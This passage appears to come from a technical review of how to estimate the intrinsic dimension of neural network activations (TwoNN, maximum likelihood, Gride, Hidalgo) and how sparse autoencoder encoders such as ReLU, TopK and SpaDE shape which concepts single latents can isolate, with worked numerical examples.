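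The estimated dimension also depends on sample size. A set of $N$ points spans at most $N - 1$ dimensions, so 50 activations can't have a linear dimension above 49. The participation ratio can underestimate the dimension even when this limit is well above the true value. For $N$ samples from a Gaussian cloud that spreads equally over $D$ directions, it is about $ND/(N + D)$. With $D = 300$, that is 75 for 100 samples and 231 for 1,000, so a rare concept can appear to have a much lower dimension than a common one even when both have the same shape.

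Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, apply linear measures to each class separately in the layers of image classifiers. For each class, they count the components needed to explain 95% of the variance and compute the entropy of the components' shares of variance. They divide this entropy by the logarithm of the number of images in the class, which scales it to between 0 and 1 and partly corrects for class size. They chose linear measures because intrinsic dimension is hard to estimate from samples. They average the final score over classes, so any differences between classes are not visible in it.

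PCA can also estimate intrinsic dimension when applied to small neighbourhoods. A short arc of a circle is almost straight, so nearly all of its variance lies in one direction. But this method again requires a threshold for which directions count, and Binnie and colleagues warn that the result can be very sensitive to that threshold.

### From neighbour distances to dimension

The number of points within distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^d$ in an evenly filled set of dimension $d$. Doubling the distance doubles the count on a line, quadruples it in a plane and multiplies it by eight in three-dimensional space. Nearest-neighbour estimators infer $d$ from this growth.

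The TwoNN estimator, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, needs only two distances per point. Let $r_1$ be the distance from an activation to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ the distance to its second nearest. If the density is constant over this small region, then for any given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball with a radius $m$ times smaller has $m^{-d}$ of the volume, so

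$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > m\right) = m^{-d}.$$

Facco and colleagues derive the same law from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. The density doesn't appear in it, because thinning out the points increases both distances by the same factor on average. The law also implies that $\log(r_2/r_1)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, which gives the estimate

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{r_{2}(x_i)}{r_{1}(x_i)}\right]^{-1}.$$

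A mean log ratio of 0.1 gives an estimated dimension of 10, and the second neighbour is then typically about 10% further away than the first. A mean of 0.5 gives dimension 2, and a mean of 0.01 gives dimension 100. High estimates are therefore sensitive to tiny differences in distance. For example, raising the mean from 0.010 to 0.011 lowers the estimate from 100 to 91.

Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, plot $-\log(1 - F)$ against $\log(r_2/r_1)$, where $F$ is the share of ratios up to that value, and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line is the estimated dimension. On samples of 2,500 points, the method gave 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined, so that it had no boundary, and 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. It gave only 6.05 for a 20-dimensional cloud with many outlying points, because a few very large ratios lowered the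 slope. Leaving out the largest tenth of the ratios changed this estimate to 22.16 and barely affected the other two, so the researchers made leaving them out standard.

The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel is older and uses $k$ neighbours instead of two. At an activation $x$ with neighbour distances $r_1, \ldots, r_k$, it is

$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

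A single activation gives only a rough estimate of the dimension. According to Binnie and colleagues, the variance of the estimate is about $d^2/(k-3)$, where $d$ is the true dimension and $k$ is the number of neighbours, so with 20 neighbours the typical error is around a quarter of the true dimension. Researchers therefore combine the estimates from many activations, and they should use the harmonic mean, which is equivalent to averaging the log ratios before inverting. For local estimates of 5 and 20, the harmonic mean is 8 and the ordinary mean is 12.5.

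### Scale and noise

Suppose activations lie on a plane, but noise moves each one slightly off it in many other directions. With few samples, neighbours are far apart compared with the noise, and the estimated dimension is about 2. With many samples, neighbours are so close that the noise makes up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rises. Facco and colleagues saw this with 50,000 points on a plane and noise in 20 directions. When they split the data into smaller sets to vary the scale, the estimate stayed at 2 for sets of about 1,000 points and increased for larger ones.

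Gride, short for generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, changes the scale without discarding data. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, explains that it uses neighbours further down the list, which gives more stable estimates than TwoNN on thinned data. Researchers often compare neighbour $2k$ with neighbour $k$ and then double $k$. For the ratio $\mu$ of the distances to neighbours $n_2$ and $n_1$, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) gives the density

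$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{n_2 - n_1 - 1}}{\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}\,B(n_2 - n_1, n_1)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. For $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$, this is $d\mu^{-d-1}$, the TwoNN law. Gride chooses the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely, usually by numerical search.

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) introduced Gride and tested it on a noisy two-dimensional Gaussian. The estimate was 2.85 when neighbour distances were about as large as the noise, and it settled near 2 at larger distances. The usual practice is to try several values of $k$ and choose one from a range where the estimate hardly changes, as *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) does.

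*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) explains that larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise but are less likely to have constant density. They may also include several turns of a tightly coiled curve, making it resemble a surface. If no range of scales gives a stable estimate, the concept may have no single dimension.

### Dimensions that differ within a dataset

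All these estimators can give one number for a whole dataset. If the data has well-separated parts with different dimensions, that number is close to the harmonic mean of the parts' dimensions, weighted by the parts' sizes. Small dimensions affect this mean more than large ones, so a single estimate for a layer may be low because one large group of activations is low-dimensional, even if many concepts in the layer have higher dimensions.

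*Data segmentation based on the local intrinsic dimension* (Allegra, Facco and colleagues, 2019) presents Hidalgo, a method that lets the dimension vary. It treats the dataset as a mixture of $K$ groups, each with its own dimension $d_k$, and estimates the dimensions and each point's group together. But a point's distance ratio gives little information about its group. For instance, a log ratio of 0.1 has a probability density of 2.7 in four dimensions and 3.7 in nine. *intRinsic* (2021), a paper on software that includes Hidalgo, notes that the distributions of this ratio overlap heavily even when the dimensions are very different.

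Hidalgo therefore also assumes that neighbours usually belong to the same group. Allegra and colleagues consider the three nearest neighbours of each point and set the probability that a neighbour shares the point's group to 0.8. Without this assumption, the method failed completely to separate two overlapping clouds, even when one had four dimensions and the other nine, but with it the separation was nearly perfect. For five clouds with dimensions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, some of them intersecting, the estimates were 0.9, 1.9, 4.2, 4.6 and 8.9. The researchers choose $K$ by increasing it until the fit stops improving.

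They also applied Hidalgo to data whose groups they didn't know in advance. In a simulation of a folding protein, described by 32 angles at each of about 31,000 moments, it found three groups with dimensions between 11.8 and 13.2 and a fourth, with dimension 22.7, that contained most of the folded states. In a brain scan, it found groups with dimensions 16.2 and 31.9, and almost all the regions involved in the subject's task were in the higher-dimensional group. In both cases, the dimension corresponded to a property that Hidalgo wasn't given, which suggests that the differences weren't just estimation errors.

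A researcher who already has concept labels can estimate each concept's dimension separately, without searching for groups. Hidalgo is still useful for checking whether a concept has the same dimension throughout. For example, "noun" might consist of a low-dimensional set of place names and a higher-dimensional set of other nouns, and a single estimate would not describe either set accurately.

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each labelled class of images separately, using pixels rather than activations. They proposed that images lie on several separate manifolds, or low-dimensional curved surfaces, roughly one per class and with different dimensions. Many researchers had assumed that natural images lie on a single manifold. For example, it should take fewer numbers to describe a handwritten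 1 than an 8.

They applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to each class in six image datasets and found that the estimated dimension varied widely between classes in all but SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. To check that the differences weren't due to chance, they drew samples of the same size, usually 1,000 images, from every class in a dataset and repeated this 11 times. Except in SVHN, the estimates varied much less between samples of one class than between classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, three classifiers tended to be less accurate on classes with higher estimated dimensions, though the correlations were only between −0.24 and −0.27.

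Another of their experiments allows a partial check against known upper limits on the dimension. They used an image generator with 120 adjustable inputs to make 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers, then another 64,000 with only one input varying. The estimates, rounded up, were 22 for the first set, whose true dimension is at most 120, and 3 for the second, whose true dimension is at most 1. The estimates were in the right order, but the smaller was too high and the larger may have been far too low. For both sets together the estimate was 5, close to the harmonic mean of 3 and 22.

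### When estimates rise and true dimensions cannot

Schulte and Rügamer (AISTATS 2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the usual estimates don't measure the intrinsic dimension of neural activations. They first tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on data of known dimension, drawing 5,000 points uniformly from balls of various dimensions, 20 times for each dimension. Both estimators gave values that were too low, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours didn't remove the problem. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger space made little difference, so the error came from the ball's own dimension rather than the dimension of the surrounding space.

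Estimates based on neighbours come out too low in high dimensions because even the nearest neighbours are far away. Suppose 5,000 points fill a ball evenly. To contain one point on average, a smaller ball around the centre needs 1.4% of the full radius in two dimensions, 43% in ten and 92% in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, more than 99% of the points lie in the outermost 5% of the radius, where they have no neighbours on one side. The number of neighbours then grows more slowly with distance, which lowers the estimate. Collecting more data doesn't help much, since the number of points needed to keep neighbours close grows exponentially with the dimension.

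Papers on neural networks therefore usually describe their estimates as lower bounds. This is not always correct, since Binnie and colleagues found that estimates were often too high for data made of rotation matrices. If the estimates were always too low in a consistent way, a rise from one layer to the next would still indicate a rise in the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer use their theorem to challenge this reasoning.

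The theorem is about Lipschitz maps, which are functions that never stretch a distance by more than some fixed factor $L$:

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|.$$

Linear layers, convolutions, ReLU and the usual normalisations all have this property, and so does any chain of them. The dimension in question is the pointwise dimension,

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x, r))}{\log r},$$

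where $\mu(B(x, r))$ is the probability that an activation lies within distance $r$ of $x$. If this probability shrinks like $r^d$, the pointwise dimension is $d$. TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator and Gride all aim at this quantity.

Because $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, every point within distance $r$ of $x$ maps to a point within distance $Lr$ of $f(x)$. The probability of lying within $Lr$ of $f(x)$ is therefore at least the probability of lying within $r$ of $x$, so it can't shrink faster than $r^d$. The constant $L$ doesn't matter in the limit, so the pointwise dimension at $f(x)$ is at most $d$. A Lipschitz layer can therefore lower the dimension, for example by flattening a surface into a line, but can't raise it. The argument works at each point separately, so it also covers data on several manifolds with different dimensions.

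TwoNN estimates nevertheless increase through the early layers of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet image classifiers, then decrease in later layers. The rise remained when Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of each of seven ImageNet classes separately in ResNet-34, so it doesn't come only from mixing classes. They found a similar early rise in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using Gride at six scales on the last token of 10,000 prompts. If a layer can't raise the true dimension, these rises mean that the bias of the estimate varies between layers.

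This contradiction is clearest for the convolutional networks, where an activation covers the whole image and depends only on the previous layer's activation. The theorem doesn't apply as directly to a transformer's activation at one token. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge that standard attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. But attention also brings in information from other tokens, so the new activation is not a function of the old activation at the same token alone, and its true dimension can rise. For example, many vision transformers have an extra classification token that starts out identical for every image and therefore has dimension zero. It can gain dimensions only from the other tokens.

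Schulte and Rügamer go further for language models, arguing that their activations have dimension zero. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many finite token sequences, and a deterministic model can produce only a countable set of activations, which has dimension zero. In the formula above, an activation that occurs with positive probability keeps that probability however small $r$ becomes, so the ratio goes to zero. The estimates for language models, however, are positive. The researchers don't extend this argument to images because they regard pixels as approximations of continuously varying light.

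The theorem and the argument about tokens both concern the limit of zero distance, while researchers often want to know how many directions matter at the distances that occur in their data. Facco and colleagues made this point about molecules. With unlimited data, an estimator should count every coordinate of every atom, but most of those directions are so stiff that the count would be useless. A layer can raise the dimension seen at a given distance. For example, activations on a strip of length 1 and width 0.001, with neighbours about 0.01 apart, look one-dimensional. If a layer makes the strip a thousand times wider, they look two-dimensional, although the strip's true dimension was 2 all along. A rising estimate may therefore reflect a real change in the activations even though their intrinsic dimension, as mathematicians define it, has not changed.

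Schulte and Rügamer reach a similar conclusion about the cause of the rise. In the early layers of the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If distances of 1.0 and 1.2 both grow by 1, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1, and the dimension estimated from this ratio alone rises from about 5.5 to 10.5. The width of the layers can't be the cause because it is 4,096 throughout, and the average angle between activations hardly changes. The activations become longer, but lengthening them all by the same factor wouldn't change the ratios, so the variance must also spread differently over the directions.

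They therefore computed the entropy of the eigenvalue shares at each layer, and its curve closely resembled that of the dimension estimates. The same was true in vision transformers and convolutional networks. They suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how widely the variance spreads, not as the dimension of a manifold. However, the two measures are not equivalent, since on a densely sampled circle the entropy measure gives 2 and TwoNN gives 1. The measures are more likely to agree when the sample is too sparse to show the bends in a curved set, which may well be the case for 10,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

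### Comparing concepts within one layer

Schulte and Rügamer's theorem compares the same data before and after a layer, so it doesn't refute comparisons of dimension between concepts in one layer, such as nouns and verbs in layer 10. But their results imply that a higher estimate doesn't guarantee a higher true dimension. The error depends on the number of samples, the density, the curvature and the noise, and two concepts in one layer may differ in all of these.

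Facco and colleagues' tests include a case where the estimates were in the wrong order. Before they left out the largest ratios, the estimate was 14.09 for the 14-dimensional cube and 6.05 for the 20-dimensional cloud. The estimates for the golden retrievers were in the right order, but the true dimensions were probably very far apart. A large gap between the estimates for two concepts is therefore better evidence of their true order than a small one, but even a large gap needs several checks.

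The simplest check is to use the same number of activations for every concept and repeat the estimate on many random subsets, as Brown and colleagues did. If the estimates for one concept vary as much as the estimates for different concepts, they give no evidence that the concepts differ in dimension. Words repeat in text, and occurrences of the same word may form a tight cluster, so that TwoNN measures variation within a word instead of variation among nouns. Limiting the number of occurrences per word reduces this problem, and removing exact duplicates avoids distances of zero.

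Two concepts with equal sample sizes can still be measured at different scales. Activations of a compact concept have closer neighbours than those of a spread-out one, so the same amount of noise raises the compact concept's dimension estimate more. Plotting Gride estimates against the typical neighbour distance instead of $k$ shows whether the two concepts still differ at the same distance. A researcher can also add a little artificial noise to both sets of activations. If this changes which concept has the higher estimate, the original ranking may also have come from noise.

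Linear and nearest-neighbour measures are most useful together. A threshold count of 2 with a TwoNN estimate near 1 suggests a circle or another curve in a plane, while values near 1 on both suggest a segment. If both are high, the concept may have many dimensions, but a curve with too few samples could give the same result. To see how much the nearest-neighbour estimate adds, one can apply the same estimator to Gaussian data with the same covariance and number of points. If the estimate for the real activations is clearly lower, that is a sign of curvature, clusters or uneven density, which the covariance doesn't capture. If the two estimates are about the same, the neighbour distances provide no evidence of a curved concept beyond what the eigenvalues show.

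## What sparse autoencoders assume about the shape of concepts

A single latent of a sparse autoencoder can isolate a concept only if the region where the latent is active contains all of the concept's activations and no others. Hindupur and colleagues build their theory on this condition. They work out which regions each type of encoder can produce and conclude that the choice of encoder limits which concepts a researcher can find.

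### Encoding as projection

An SAE's nonlinearity $g$ acts on the list of scores $v_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, one for each latent. Hindupur and colleagues show that applying it usually amounts to finding the nearest point in some set $S$:

$$g(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|^2.$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every list without negative numbers. The list in $S$ nearest to the scores (2, −1, 0.5) is (2, 0, 0.5). A TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ highest scores, so its $S$ contains the non-negative lists with at most $k$ nonzero entries. With $k = 1$, the list nearest to the same scores is (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU, another common choice, keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and replaces it with zero otherwise. It is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, rather than a single projection. Both parts are projections up to shifting and scaling.

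Training then becomes a two-level optimisation. The outer level looks for a decoder $D$ and codes $z$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where $R$ penalises codes with many or large entries. This is the older problem of sparse coding, in which one may search for the best non-negative $z$ separately for each activation. In an SAE, $z$ has to be the encoder's output, which is itself the solution of an inner problem, the projection of $x$'s scores onto $S$. This makes encoding fast, but it rules out codes that a free search might have chosen. Since the outer problem is nearly the same for all SAEs, Hindupur and colleagues attribute the differences in what they find to the inner one.

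The restrictions come from the particular scores and sets. The two-level form alone adds none, because one can write any function as the solution of some minimisation problem.

### Where a latent is active

The receptive field of latent $k$ is the set of all $x$ for which $z_k$ is positive. The table gives the receptive fields that Hindupur and colleagues derive for four encoders. They designed one of these, SpaDE, to avoid the restrictions of the other three.

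| Encoder | Receptive field | What isolating a concept requires | Active latents per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | half-space | a flat boundary | varies |
| TopK | union of pyramids with a common corner | separation by direction | at most $k$ |
| SpaDE | union of polytopes around a prototype | separation by distance | varies, at least 1 |

The derivations all start from the fact that, for a fixed set of active latents, each of these encoders is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. An encoder therefore divides activation space into regions, one for each possible set of active latents, and a latent's receptive field is the union of the regions where it is active.

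For ReLU, this union doesn't depend on the other latents and is the half-space $w_k \cdot x + b_k > 0$. JumpReLU replaces the zero with $\theta_k$, which shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. Both types of latent therefore require linear separability. Varying dimension is less of a problem for these encoders, since they can activate two latents for one concept and thirty for another.

Hindupur and colleagues analyse TopK without the constants $b_i$. A set $M$ of $k$ latents is active when each of them scores at least as high as every latent outside $M$:

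$$w_m \cdot x \ge w_q \cdot x \quad \text{for all } m \in M,\ q \notin M.$$

With $s$ latents, this gives $k(s - k)$ inequalities. None of them has a constant term, so if $x$ satisfies them, every positive multiple of $x$ does too. The region is therefore an infinite pyramid with its apex at the origin, and the receptive field is a union of such pyramids. To isolate a concept, a latent needs a range of directions that no other concept occupies. It can't isolate one of several concentric layers around the origin, because every ray from the origin crosses all of them.

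Most implementations first subtract a learned vector from $x$, which moves the common corner of the pyramids. This matters for the seven clusters from earlier, one in the middle of a ring of six. If the corner is at the centre of the middle cluster, every pyramid contains part of that cluster, so no latent can isolate any of the seven. But if the ring has radius 1, the clusters have radius 0.1 and the corner is 3 units from the centre, in line with a gap in the ring, then all seven clusters lie in different directions from the corner. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ could then in principle give each cluster its own latent. Separation by direction is therefore a weaker requirement than it may appear, although all latents share one corner and training has to find a good place for it.

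If each latent also has its own constant, the pyramids no longer need a common corner. Zhang and colleagues give an example on a line with $k = 2$ and the scores $1$, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. The latent with the constant score is among the top two at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$ but not at $x = 0$, so its receptive field has two separate pieces, which is impossible for a ReLU latent.

TopK has trouble with concepts of varying dimension because it fixes the number of active latents. A reconstruction is a weighted sum of at most $k$ decoder vectors plus a constant, so if the same latents are active throughout a concept, the reconstructions can span at most $k$ dimensions. For a concept that varies equally in 30 directions, $k = 8$ then leaves at least 22/30 (73%) of the variance unexplained. The encoder can reduce this error by activating different latents for different parts of the concept, but then no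 group of eight represents the whole concept. For a one-dimensional concept, the same encoder may activate eight latents when one would be enough.

Some evidence suggests that these shapes occur in practice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* maps which latent is most active at points around the weekday activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The boundaries between latents depend on the encoder. The map shows separation by angle for TopK and linear separation for a standard ReLU SAE.

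Hindupur and colleagues call the link between receptive fields and concepts a duality because one can derive which concepts an encoder's latents can isolate, or design an encoder from the known shape of some concepts. A receptive field only needs to match a concept's shape where there are activations. A half-space, for example, isolates a round cluster perfectly if its boundary runs through the empty space between the cluster and all other activations. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between separating a concept from the rest of the existing data, which a half-space may do, and approximating the concept's shape in the surrounding space, which a half-space does badly. The difference matters for new inputs because the latent will also be active for anything unfamiliar that falls on the concept's side of the boundary.

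### How SpaDE works

SpaDE stands for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, which is a point in activation space rather than a direction. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype and applies a function called sparsemax:

$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}(v), \qquad v_i = -\lambda \|x - w_i\|^2.$$

Sparsemax projects the scores onto the probability simplex, the set of non-negative lists that add up to 1. It subtracts the same number $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing $\tau$ so that the total is 1. The positive number $\lambda$, learned in training, controls how quickly a latent's score falls with distance.

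Suppose there are three prototypes on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, and the activation is at 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are −1.44, −0.04 and −0.64. Then $\tau$ is −0.84, which gives the code (0, 0.8, 0.2). If the decoder uses the prototypes as its vectors, the reconstruction is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, which is exact.

Along the line, the middle latent equals $1 - |x|$ between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. A ReLU latent on a line can't be active only on such an interval, because its receptive field extends to infinity on one side. SpaDE's middle latent has a bounded receptive field because it has neighbours on both sides. The latent at 1 has no neighbour beyond it and is active for every positive $x$. In the seven-cluster example, with ring radius 1 and cluster radius 0.1, a prototype at the centre of each cluster gives every latent an F1 score of 1 for any $\lambda$ above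 1.25.

The number of active latents can vary because a code can lie at a corner of the simplex, where one entry is nonzero, on an edge, where two are, or on a face with more. This lets SpaDE adapt to a concept's dimension, since writing a point as a weighted average of prototypes generally takes two prototypes on a segment, three in a plane and $d + 1$ in $d$ dimensions. But the number also depends on $\lambda$ and the spacing of the prototypes. For the activation at 0.2, $\lambda = 4$ gives the code (0, 1, 0) and $\lambda = 0.25$ gives (0.15, 0.5, 0.35), so the same point can activate from one to three latents. The number of active latents therefore measures dimension only when $\lambda$ and the spacing suit the data, as one choice of settings did in Hindupur and colleagues' synthetic experiments.

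The inner optimisation explains the role of $\lambda$. SpaDE's code is the list $\pi$ in the simplex that minimises

$$\sum_i \pi_i \|x - w_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\pi\|^2.$$

The first term alone would put all the weight on the nearest prototype, while the second favours spreading the weight across prototypes. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the second term, so fewer latents are active.

SpaDE also needs a different training penalty. ReLU SAEs often penalise the sum of the latents, but in SpaDE this sum is always 1. Hindupur and colleagues instead use the penalty $\sum_i z_i \|x - w_i\|^2$, from a method called K-Deep Simplex. It pulls active prototypes towards the activations, and they hope this will keep latents from settling on directions that don't occur in the data.

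### Why SpaDE is piecewise linear

SpaDE's formula contains squares, yet its output is an exactly piecewise linear function of the activation, like the $1 - |x|$ in the example. Each score expands to

$$v_i = -\lambda\|x\|^2 + 2\lambda\, w_i \cdot x - \lambda\|w_i\|^2.$$

The term $-\lambda\|x\|^2$ is the same for every latent, and sparsemax ignores any number added to all scores, because $\tau$ shifts by the same amount. Only linear terms and constants are left. If $M$ is the set of active latents, $\bar{w}$ the average of their prototypes and $\overline{\|w\|^2}$ the average of their squared lengths, then

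$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(2\lambda (w_i - \bar{w}) \cdot x - \lambda\big(\|w_i\|^2 - \overline{\|w\|^2}\big) + \frac{1}{|M|}\Big).$$

The weights and constants stay the same wherever $M$ does. Hindupur and colleagues therefore describe SpaDE as a locally adaptive ReLU SAE, whose weights depend on which prototypes are nearby. The receptive field of a latent is a union of convex polytopes, which together can approximate a curved boundary.

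Because of this cancellation, SpaDE gives the same output as an encoder that adds the constants $b_i = -\lambda\|w_i\|^2$ to linear scores and then applies sparsemax. Linear scores with these constants can therefore produce the flexible receptive fields that Hindupur and colleagues attribute to using distances. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ and similar constants would also have local receptive fields, since its highest score would belong to the nearest prototype. Some of the contrast between TopK and SpaDE in the table is thus due to SpaDE having separate constants and TopK lacking them.

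### What SpaDE assumes

Hindupur and colleagues list several limits of SpaDE and don't present it as the best SAE for every purpose. One limit is that it relies on Euclidean distance to tell concepts apart. If two concepts differ only slightly in position but each varies widely in other directions, a prototype may be close to activations of both, so its latent will be active for both.

The experiments were also limited to mutually exclusive concepts, such as parts of speech, where a token that is a noun is not also a verb. Many concepts occur together. Suppose ten independent features each add their own vector to the activation when present. If the vectors are perpendicular, a ReLU SAE can represent all ten with ten latents, while an SAE with one prototype for each combination of features would need 1,024. SpaDE may find a solution with fewer latents by averaging prototypes, but its latents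 always sum to 1. When several concepts are present, the latents for one can rise only if others fall.

Requiring each code to add up to 1 restricts reconstruction less than it seems to. Hindupur and colleagues prove that if non-negative sparse codes can describe a dataset, codes that add up to 1 can describe a rescaled version of it with one more decoder vector. The rescaling brings every code's total to at most 1, and the extra vector is all zeros, so its coefficient can make up the remainder without changing the reconstruction. The proof shows that such codes exist, but it doesn't show that SpaDE's encoder would produce them.

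Finally, latents can become too specialised. If ten latents each cover a different tenth of a concept and nothing else, each has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1, so its F1 score is 0.18. A researcher looking for one latent per concept would count this as a failure.

### Groups of latents

The duality argument is about single latents, so a concept that no single latent isolates may still be present in several of them together. If an SAE reconstructs activations accurately, anything that can be computed from the activations can be computed almost as well from the reconstructions, and hence from the latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, on which Lubana and Fel also worked, makes this point. It argues that SAEs that reconstruct well must have preserved the geometry, so the question is whether their latents organise it usefully. Hindupur and colleagues' claim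 that an SAE determines what a researcher can see at all is therefore too strong, unless the researcher looks at latents only one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much better groups of latents detect a concept than single latents do. They ranked the latents of trained SAEs by F1 score for a concept, grouped the best few, and counted the group as active only where all its members were active. On synthetic clusters, one ReLU latent reached an F1 score of 0.41 for a cluster surrounded by others, while a group of seven reached 0.89. Each latent in the group excluded some of the neighbouring clusters. In a TopK SAE, the score rose from 0.44 with one latent to 0.96 with three.

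A group of latents can also help when the concept is linearly separable. A single half-space can isolate a cluster at the edge, but in one of the ReLU SAEs the best latent for such a cluster scored only 0.475, while three latents together scored 0.996. The low score came from that SAE's training rather than the cluster's position.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ten classes of photographs and the five star ratings of Yelp reviews. With a ReLU encoder, 13 of these 15 concepts scored best with more than one latent. Across both encoders, however, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single TopK latent. Their explanation is that other latents with higher pre-activations can keep a TopK latent from activating in parts of its half-space. This improves its score if those parts contain mostly other concepts, and lowers it if they contain the target concept. The result supports Hindupur and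 colleagues' view that the encoder matters, but also shows that one latent is often enough in a TopK SAE.

Zhang and colleagues used labels to choose their latents. Finding the right group without labels is harder, because an SAE with 4,096 latents has about 11 billion groups of three, and most of them probably mean nothing. Groups of ReLU latents also can't isolate a ring around another cluster. That would require a different rule, such as one latent being active and another inactive.

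*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several encoders, including SpaDE, on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. It measured how strongly the best single latent correlated with each concept, using generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. SpaDE had scored best in Hindupur and colleagues' experiments, but here TopK and an SAE trained on differences between pairs of activations did best among the unsupervised methods. Classifiers that used all the latents recovered the concepts almost perfectly for every type of SAE, and about ten latents were generally enough. This is good evidence that latents represent concepts jointly. But the study is a weak test of SpaDE's advantage, because linear probes could already detect these concepts in the original activations, so there was little need for curved boundaries.

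### Other encoders for structure that is not flat

A different approach is to choose latents one after another. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, into an SAE encoder. It starts with the activation as the residual $r$, finds the decoder vector $D_j$ of length 1 that has the largest inner product with $r$, and subtracts its contribution:

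$$r \leftarrow r - (D_j \cdot r)\, D_j.$$

It then repeats this with the new residual, which is perpendicular to the vector just chosen. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the reconstruction error falls at each step, which other SAEs don't guarantee.

Suppose the decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 1). An encoder that computes both inner products at once gets 1 and 1.4. Its reconstruction is (1.84, 1.12), which double-counts the part the two vectors share. Matching pursuit first chooses the second vector with weight 1.4, then gives the first a weight of only 0.16, so its reconstruction is (1, 1.12).

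Each step is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on the earlier choices, so later latents are nonlinear functions of the activation. Costa and colleagues designed the method for hierarchies, in which the vector for "animal" may be perpendicular to the one for "dog" while the vectors for "dog" and "cat" overlap. Steps can be added after training, so the number of active latents can vary. With a fixed number of steps, however, doubling the activation doubles every residual and doesn't change which latents are chosen. The receptive fields therefore still consist of rays from a common corner, as in TopK without separate constants, and no latent can isolate a single layer of an onion around that corner.

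Bilinear autoencoders can handle onions. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent is the product of two linear functions,

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x),$$

where $l_j$ and $r_j$ are learned vectors. Such a latent is positive in two opposite wedges, where both factors have the same sign. It can also be negative, and it has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so on its own it can't tell opposite activations apart.

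The benefit comes from adding latents together. If one latent has $l = r = (1, 0)$ and another has $l = r = (0, 1)$, their sum is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the squared distance from the origin. One threshold on this sum isolates the inside of a circle, and two thresholds isolate a ring. Other weighted sums give ellipses, cones and similar quadratic surfaces, which researchers can study from the weights alone. The formula has no linear terms, so these surfaces are centred on the origin unless researchers add a constant coordinate to the activation.

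The decoder also differs from an ordinary SAE's in that it reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. An activation of width 768 has 589,824 such products. Dooms and Gauderis found a way to compute the reconstruction error without listing the products, but the computing time still grows with the square of the number of latents.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) report in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that combining quadratic latents systematically lowers reconstruction error in language models. They also found that autoencoders with different built-in geometric assumptions recovered the same subspace of the activations but had different individual latents. If this also holds for ReLU, TopK and SpaDE, the choice of encoder affects how latents divide up a subspace more than which subspace they find.

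## Experiments on synthetic data with known geometry

With synthetic data, researchers choose the position, shape and dimension of every concept, so they can check whether trained sparse autoencoders fail where the shapes of their receptive fields imply they should. Hindupur and colleagues ran one experiment on separability and one on dimension. Both use Gaussian clusters, clouds of points that thin out away from a centre, to represent concepts.

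### Six clusters in a plane

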